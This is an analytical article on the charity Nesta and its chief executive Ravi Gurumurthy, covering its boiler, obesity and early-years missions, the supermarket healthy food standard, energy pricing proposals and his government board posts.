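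The estimate comes from surveys of more than 2,000 adults. In early October 2022, 21 per cent said they had lowered their boiler's flow temperature at some point, and by March 2023 that had risen to 32 per cent. Across Britain's 28 million or so households, a rise of 11 percentage points is about 3.1 million households. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.3 million to 3.9 million.

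The surveys also can't separate the campaign's effect from other influences that winter. Gas was expensive, and the government, energy companies and the consumer champion Martin Lewis were all giving the same advice. Nesta argues that some of them did so because of its research, which is plausible. A narrower count includes only the 214,000 people who used the online tool and told Nesta they had turned their boilers down. Their savings would come to about £20 million and 37,000 tonnes a year.

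Nesta calculated the savings by multiplying those 3.1 million homes by a modelled saving for each one, £96 and 173 kilograms, and rounding the results, without using meter readings from the homes. It measured real gas use in a separate trial, reported in *The impact of boiler optimisation on gas consumption and household comfort*. The trial covered 60,468 customers of Loop, an energy advice app, for 90 days from January 2023. One group got a single email recommending 60°C, which was also the campaign's advice. Another got three emails recommending 60°C, then 55°C in March and 50°C in April. A control group got no emails.

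The single email had no detectable effect on gas use, while the three emails cut it by 0.4 per cent. In the final survey, 34 per cent of the people who got three emails said they had turned their boilers down in the past three months, compared with 13 per cent of the control group. If those figures held for everyone in the trial, each extra household that turned its boiler down saved about 2 per cent of its gas, a quarter of what the laboratory work had suggested.

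There are good reasons why the trial may understate the effect. Almost two-thirds of survey respondents had already lowered their flow temperature at some point, many probably because of the campaign, so some were only lowering it further. More than half of all participants read none of Loop's emails. People who had acted may also have been keener to answer the survey. But the trial did not confirm the saving of £96 a home on which Nesta's totals depend.

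Even if its reported results are accurate, the campaign achieved only about 2 per cent of the emissions cut that Nesta wants by 2030, as Nesta acknowledged in a case study, *Money Saving Boiler Challenge*. Nesta has since moved away from making gas boilers more efficient, because replacing them matters more in the long run.

### The 2025 update

Nesta kept its three missions in the 2025 update and set three priorities: putting more resources into the missions, doing more policy work and preparing to scale. To free resources, it ended three smaller lines of work that it had called "areas of exploration". Pesaran explained that these were hedges in case one of the main missions turned out to be hopeless. But Nesta could not get far with them in its spare time, and it was tempted to switch to them when the main work became difficult.

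In 2021 Nesta chose to focus on ages 0 to 5 and 11 to 16 because together those years accounted for 80 per cent of the gap in later life outcomes. It later dropped secondary education because it concluded that it could make the most difference before children start school.

Nesta dropped its work on loneliness because it saw no quick way to prove that loneliness causes poor health. The two are strongly correlated, but illness can also make people lonely. In 2021 Nesta had repeated the claim that loneliness is as harmful as smoking 15 cigarettes a day, so it deserves some credit for looking at the evidence and stopping. It also dropped its work on productivity, including research on "green jobs", because this did not directly cut carbon emissions.

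The second priority was more policy work, since Nesta had found possible policy changes that would help each mission. Nesta can develop a healthier menu with one restaurant chain, for example, but only a government can make every chain change. The main product of this work so far is a "blueprint" for halving obesity, which draws on more than 2,000 research papers to compare over 30 policies by cost, likely effect and strength of evidence. With this work, Gurumurthy partly returned to the method of his Whitehall years.

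The third priority responded to a weakness. Nesta admitted that it had put more effort into designing and testing than into scaling. In February 2025 it launched a "Scaling Accelerator" to teach its staff how to spread what works. Gurumurthy wrote in the update that the hardest part, "driving impact at real scale", was still to come.

### Can Nesta meet the targets?

Gurumurthy also wrote that Nesta still had "a line of sight" to achieving all three missions. Pesaran more bluntly called success by 2030 "improbable – but not impossible". Pesaran's assessment is closer to the figures, but even it looks too optimistic for home heating.

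Heat pumps make up about 3 per cent of new heating installations. Nesta says that they and other low-carbon systems need to reach 50 per cent by 2030, which would require the number of installations to double every year. In its 2024/25 report, Nesta counted 8,800 skilled installers, against a target of 40,000 by 2027. Only 23 per cent of owner-occupiers were likely to get a heat pump, against a target of 66 per cent.

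The Climate Change Committee's path to net zero requires 450,000 heat pumps a year by 2030, according to Which?'s *Engaging homeowners*. Ten years at that rate would equip 4.5 million homes, fewer than the 5 million that Nesta said in 2021 its target would need. Heat networks could supply some of the rest. Emissions can also fall for other reasons, such as mild winters or high gas prices, so the UK might get closer to the 30 per cent cut than expected from the heat pump figures, or even meet it, without the change in heating that Nesta is working for.

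On child development, Nesta reported only a "minimal" improvement in England in 2024/25 and a decline in Scotland, and said that Wales lacked the data to track progress. The government wants 75 per cent of five-year-olds in England to reach a good level of development by 2028, up from 67.7 per cent. Meeting this target would help, but Nesta's goal is to narrow the gap between rich and poor children. That gap could stay the same or widen while the overall share rises, if better-off children gain more. Nesta recognises this and argues that ministers should meet their target in a way that helps children from every background.

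Nesta concedes that obesity has been "stubbornly persistent". In Wales it adjusted official survey data for people's tendency to misreport their weight, and found that obesity was more common than earlier estimates suggested. It still argues that the goal is achievable, because many people's intake already varies by more than 216 calories from one day to the next, and small changes to the food on sale could lower the average without much effort from anyone. But people lose weight slowly, so under Nesta's timetable the food on sale has to change by 2029, and governments must be seriously discussing the necessary policies by 2027.

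Weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which Nesta did not plan for, may be the quickest way to halve obesity. Nesta now describes them as potentially viable, though expensive, but not enough in the long term, because a healthier food supply would help people to keep the weight off and rely less on medication. If the drugs did halve obesity, Nesta would have met its target largely through the work of pharmaceutical companies. It began to develop a framework for measuring its own contribution only in 2024/25, four years into the strategy.

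## Policy drawn from practice: public views and government board posts

Gurumurthy thinks governments should find something that already works and then ask which law, subsidy or regulation would help it spread. He calls this reverse engineering policy from practice. In his interview with Hashemi, he said policymakers too often legislate "without knowing the answer". He loved the scale at which central government could act but felt "very divorced from practice" there. Local government and humanitarian work brought him closer to practice, but he found their limits frustrating.

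The Climate Change Act, which he helped to design, is hard to reconcile with this view. In 2008 nobody knew exactly how Britain would cut its emissions by 80 per cent, and no town could have tried out a national target first. The best defence is that the Act set the target and left the methods to be worked out later in practice. That defence does not apply to Every Child Matters, which gave every council in England the same management structure.

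### Third-best measures, think tanks and the civil service

Gurumurthy is impatient with people who propose an ideal policy and then despise politicians for not adopting it. He told Hashemi that a worldwide carbon price is the obvious answer to climate change, but that it is "lazy" to stop there. In his view, there is usually a "third best" measure that would still have a large effect, and he would look for one that is too technical for opponents to exploit politically.

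The tax on sugary soft drinks, which he praised in the New Statesman, is an example of what he means. The government announced it in 2016 and introduced it in 2018, by which time most manufacturers had cut the sugar in their drinks below the taxable level. By his figures, sugar consumption from soft drinks fell 30 per cent between 2015 and 2018, while the industry kept its sales and profits.

Few people will defend a policy designed to avoid a public argument, and hardly any voters will notice if ministers don't follow through on it. Gurumurthy did not address this problem in the interview, and it is a fair description of what has happened to his main proposal on food.

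He also believes think tanks have less influence than people imagine. He says "very very few" of their ideas got through during his time in government, because a good internal strategy unit has more knowledge and rigour. He considers American think tanks stronger because they have more money and their staff move in and out of office. But an insider who hears a think tank's idea second-hand may not recognise its source, and Nesta's own plan for supermarkets went from a report written outside government into government policy, though Nesta has an endowment and its own data scientists, which most think tanks lack.

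Gurumurthy advises charities either to work out who has power and take those people a great idea, or to campaign so loudly that nobody can ignore them. He warns that answering consultations and courting Parliament can make charities feel busy while changing little.

Gurumurthy believes the most useful reform would be a single civil service for central and local government, in which people would have to work in both to be promoted. His short time at a London council persuaded him of this, though he conceded that it would be "really hard to do". Council staff answer to elected councillors, and that accountability could weaken if their careers depended on Whitehall. More job moves would also mean more turnover. Compulsory secondments might achieve much of the same benefit without merging the two workforces.

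### Health targets for supermarkets

Gurumurthy's main example of his method is Nesta's work on food, part of its mission to halve obesity. Nesta would help one supermarket to make its stores healthier, persuade investors to back a single measure of healthiness, and then ask government to make that measure compulsory.

The measure builds on the nutrient profiling model, which the government already uses to restrict the advertising and promotion of unhealthy food. A product gains points for calories, sugar, saturated fat and salt, and loses them for fibre, protein, fruit, vegetables and nuts, so a high score is bad. Nesta reverses and stretches the scale with a formula from the University of Oxford:

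converted score = 70 − 2 × original score

Carrots score −6 on the original scale, which converts to 82. The converted scores for chicken thighs and chocolate ice cream are 70 and 36. Nesta then averages the scores of everything a retailer sells, weighted by kilograms. A shop that sold only carrots and chocolate ice cream, in equal weights, would score 59.

When the target is an average, every improvement a retailer makes counts towards it. If the target were instead a minimum share of "healthy" products, a retailer would gain only when a product crossed the "healthy" threshold, and would have little reason to improve its least healthy products.

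Nesta wants each of the 11 largest grocers to reach a score of 69. It first estimated that this would cut obesity by about 23 per cent, About Manchester reported. Nesta later put the cut at around a fifth, and its 2026 paper *The healthy food standard* gives a similar figure based on newer data.

| | Earlier analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the 11 retailers | 67 | 66 |
| Best retailer's score | 68.4 | about 67.6 |
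| Cut in calories per person per day | about 80, among people with excess weight | 79, among all adults |
| Cut in obesity | about a fifth | 19 per cent in adults, 23 per cent in children |
| Value to society per year | £17 billion | £20 billion |

The 2026 model starts from what households bought in 2024 and finds the fewest changes that would raise each retailer to the target of 69. It can improve the recipes of up to a fifth of suitable products, by up to 10 points each, and raise or lower the sales of up to 15 per cent of products, by up to a tenth. Revenue must stay within 0.1 per cent of its current level. In the model, every retailer reached the target, and the sector as a whole had to change only about 5 per cent of its products. Nesta then converted the calorie reduction into weight loss and estimated that adult obesity would fall from about 30 per cent to 24 per cent.

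The model predicts the 20 per cent fall in adult obesity only if every retailer hits the target, and no country has tested the policy. Nesta acknowledges that retailers could earn the same points by cutting salt, which would help to prevent strokes but not obesity. The model covers only food that people take home, so it would miss any lost calories that shoppers made up with takeaways. Nesta had little evidence on how far recipes can change. It calls a gain of 10 points ambitious (switching from fried to baked crisps gains about 14). When Nesta modelled stricter limits on recipe changes, the predicted fall in adult obesity was still 15 to 20 per cent. Even the full effect would be only two-fifths of what Nesta's mission requires.

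### What the Asda trials add

Nesta had settled on compulsory targets for all supermarkets by the start of its partnership with Asda, before most of the practical work. The two announced the partnership in September 2023, and a week later The Grocer reported that Nesta was about to propose the targets. Asda and Sainsbury's already supported the idea. The government adopted it in 2025, and Asda published the results of its trials in June 2026, though Nesta may have seen early results before then.

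Nesta and Asda ran eight small trials, in between 4 and 20 stores, on frozen food, snacks and fresh produce. They changed the placement, signs and shelf space for healthier products, and the incentives for customers to buy more of them. Six of the eight trials raised sales of healthier products, according to Retail Gazette's *Asda*. Asda (2026) said most of the trials produced double-digit growth, and The Grocer's *Asda boosts sales of healthy food by 25% through nudge trials* put the largest increase at almost 25 per cent.

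These results are encouraging for Asda, but they are weak evidence that obesity would fall. Customers who buy more healthy food may be adding it to their usual shop. The trials also did not test changes to recipes, prices or the range of products on sale. Nesta's model relies more on new recipes than on shifting sales, and it shows that the target is much harder to reach through sales alone.

Other evidence suggests that rearranging shops has limits. In a Nesta experiment, 8,361 people filled in an imaginary order at a simulated supermarket, and removing the discounts on unhealthy treats made no significant difference to the calories they chose. In real shops, the average score of the 11 retailers did not change between 2021 and 2024, even though restrictions on where they could display unhealthy food began in October 2022. Nesta concludes that Britain needs a stronger policy. The Grocer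 reported that Asda told a Commons committee its trials were at least ten times more effective than the restrictions, but Asda has an interest in showing that retailers do better than regulators. Teresa Pais of the British Nutrition Foundation told The Grocer that nudges should be combined with lower prices for healthy food and better recipes.

Investors have shown interest, though other organisations have done some of the organising. The Food Foundation (2026), a charity, has briefed investors on the policy and planned further guidance with ShareAction, which campaigns for responsible investment. Companies have not yet agreed on one measure. The Food Foundation's *Healthy food sales reporting* found that only Asda published the average score that Nesta recommends. Sainsbury's used its own definition of healthy food, and some retailers measured sales by number of items instead of weight,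 so six small yogurts counted the same as a one-kilogram tub.

### What government has done, and what industry says

The UK government announced a "healthy food standard" in 2025 as part of its 10-year health plan for the NHS. Under the plans in *Healthy food revolution to tackle obesity epidemic*, large food businesses will have to report how healthy their sales are. Ministers will then set targets, which each business can meet in its own way. The announcement quoted Gurumurthy. The standard's design is recognisably Nesta's, but it extends beyond supermarkets to restaurants and other large food companies.

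Very little has happened since. Obesity Health Alliance's *Health Experts Warn Government is Running Out of Time to Deliver Promised* (2026) reported on 12 November that ministers had still not published a consultation, and 68 organisations and experts wrote to the health secretary to complain. According to the Food Foundation's briefing, the government plans to require reporting in this Parliament but to introduce targets for individual companies only in the next. Nesta has pressed Parliament for faster action and wants both the reporting requirement and the targets before the next election. It expects retailers to need up to three years to reach the target, so the policy can now do little to reduce obesity by 2030.

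Supermarkets dislike the cost and feel singled out. Retail leaders told The Grocer that supplying the data alone would cost "tens of millions" of pounds, and they want no targets until all large food companies can report comparable figures. The Grocer also reported Nesta's forecast that introducing the scheme would cost £45 million, so the two estimates may be close. Daniel Gordon, a former chief economist at the Competition Commission, assessed the plan and expected no significant cost to businesses or shoppers.

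Stuart Machin, the chief executive of M&S, said the plan would add cost with "no discernible improvement in public health", according to City AM's *Supermarkets hit out at government plans to cut calories from Brits’ baskets*. He also complained that it targeted supermarkets when almost half the public eat takeaways and fast food every week, and that it ignored alcohol. The government's wider version partly addresses his objection about takeaways.

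The scoring model is also in dispute. The government published a newer version in January 2026 but has not yet applied it to its restrictions on advertising and promotions. *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (Obesity Health Alliance, 2026) estimated that 45 of 68 products on end-of-aisle displays in a Tesco store would pass the old version but fail the new one. Armstrong (2026), in *Government warned 'unworkable' new healthy food rules will backfire*, reported fears that shops could no longer place smoothies, yoghurts and cereals near their entrances. Nesta's target of 69 uses the old version, so it would need recalculating if ministers switched.

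Retail Times' *Food and drink manufacturers lead push for world-first healthy food sales reporting* (2026) says five manufacturers, including Danone and Premier Foods, will report voluntarily from 2027 and want reporting to become compulsory, on the old model. But Food Foundation's *The State of the Nation's Food Industry spotlight report 2026* (2026) found that only one of 42 companies had set a new target for healthy sales in the past year. That supports Gurumurthy's case for compulsion, though it adds nothing to the evidence on obesity.

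### Electricity and gas bills

Gurumurthy wants electricity to become cheaper relative to gas, so that people have a financial reason to replace their boilers. Electricity bills include the cost of subsidies for wind and solar farms built over the previous decade, and he told the New Statesman that he would move this cost to gas bills.

He quantified the problem in *A plan for Britain*, the cover essay of Prospect's July 2026 issue. Electricity costs 3.6 times as much as gas, and taking about £1.7 billion off electricity bills would cut the ratio to roughly 3. A heat pump that produces three units of heat from one unit of electricity, the figure he gave the New Statesman, would then cost the same to run as a perfectly efficient gas boiler, instead of a fifth more. Real boilers waste some gas, so at a ratio of 3 the heat pump would be cheaper.

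Moving the cost to gas bills would hurt people who cannot afford to switch to electric heating, many of them poor. As a partial answer, the essay proposes that households pay nothing upfront for electric heating and repay the cost through their bills, with a guarantee that they would pay less than with gas. It also proposes a "gas price stabiliser", which would stop gas bills from falling when world prices dip and pass the savings to electricity customers.

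In the November 2025 Budget, the government chose to charge taxpayers instead of gas customers. It agreed to pay three-quarters of what households contribute to an older renewable subsidy scheme, for three years from April 2026. The essay does not specify who should pay for the further £1.7 billion.

### AI and the best teachers

Gurumurthy told Hashemi that AI could change how public services find and spread good ideas, and gave teaching as an example. Schools can already identify the teachers whose poor pupils do best, but not what those teachers do differently. He suggested using AI to search lesson recordings made during the pandemic for teaching habits associated with better results. Researchers would test those habits before schools adopted them widely.

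This is a form of "positive deviance", the study of people who get unusually good results in the same circumstances as everyone else. It can turn up methods that no expert would have designed. But a habit that good teachers share may not be what makes them good. They may ask more open questions because their classes are already calm, for example, and software that checks hundreds of habits will find some that match good results by chance. Gurumurthy's testing stage is meant to weed out such habits. Lessons taught online in a pandemic may also be a poor guide to an ordinary classroom.

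In the Prospect essay, Gurumurthy also said AI companies need computing power, data and homes for their staff. He wanted major public contracts for AI infrastructure to use open standards and allow the government to change supplier. He praised the AI Security Institute, a government body, as proof that Britain can quickly build a leading technical institution. He took no position in either the interview or the essay on AI safety or on how governments should regulate AI.

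### A plan for Britain

The Prospect essay, published when Labour was about to change prime minister, offered a programme to whoever took over. Gurumurthy called its philosophy "market socialism", meaning that the state should set a direction and build shared infrastructure, and private companies should then compete. India, for instance, built a public system for digital identity and payments, and a taxi app developed on such open infrastructure forced Uber to stop charging rickshaw drivers a daily commission.

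Some of the proposals closely follow his method. Open banking, which lets people share their bank data with other companies, now has 15 million users a month in Britain, and he would extend the idea to health records. He would test a simpler planning system in Cambridge and the planned new towns before using it elsewhere.

Some of his other proposals are closer to the ideal solutions he criticises other people for demanding. He would replace council tax and stamp duty with a proportionate property tax, and tax income from work and investments at the same rates. To make this politically possible, the government would publish its plan at the start of a Parliament and carry it out in stages. He would also weaken the "triple lock", which raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 per cent. Pensions would instead rise by the average of the three, and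 the savings would pay for a national care service. He argued that pensioners would accept this more readily than they did the cut to winter fuel payments, because their income would still rise.

The essay also partly conflicts with his respect for local government. It supports devolution, but under its proposals central government would decide all large housing developments, and councils that kept missing their targets would lose their planning powers. He wrote that if residents' objections stopped Manchester from building, London should "force it to do so".

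### Posts in public bodies

Gurumurthy has joined the boards of two public bodies whose policies Nesta tries to influence. According to the government's page *Ravi Gurumurthy*, he became lead non-executive director of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero on 1 May 2025, for a term ending on 1 May 2028. A non-executive director advises and scrutinises an organisation but does not run it. As lead, he is deputy chair of the board, chairs its meetings when the secretary of state is away, and assesses the department's most senior official each year.

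He joined the board of NHS England in August 2025. He also co-chaired a working group for the 10-year health plan, which adopted Nesta's food policy, though it is unclear whether his group dealt with food. Nuffield College's profile, *Ravi Gurumurthy*, listed both board posts in mid-July 2026. The prime minister changed that month, and new ministers can choose different advisers, so it is unclear whether he has kept the posts.

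These posts fit his advice to charities to find out where power lies, but they also create a conflict of interest. Nesta campaigns for heat pumps and cheaper electricity, which are the energy department's responsibility. It also owns stakes in companies, including the home renovation business Furbnow, that could gain from such policies. Whitehall's governance code allows outside interests but requires departments to publish them and explain how they manage any conflict. As a non-executive, Gurumurthy has no vote on policy, so the main risk is that Nesta gets better access and information than its opponents.

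Prospect's podcast page *Ravi Gurumurthy has a plan for Britain* named both posts and said he had written the essay in a personal capacity. This matters because the essay offered advice to Labour, and a charity can campaign for policies but cannot support a political party. The essay described the government as "adrift", which was unusually blunt for a departmental board member. Nesta's podcast has since taken up one of the essay's themes. In *How Andy Burnham can bring the UK’s essential services under public control*, Gurumurthy and the economist Tony Curzon Price discussed how a new government could gain more control without nationalisation.
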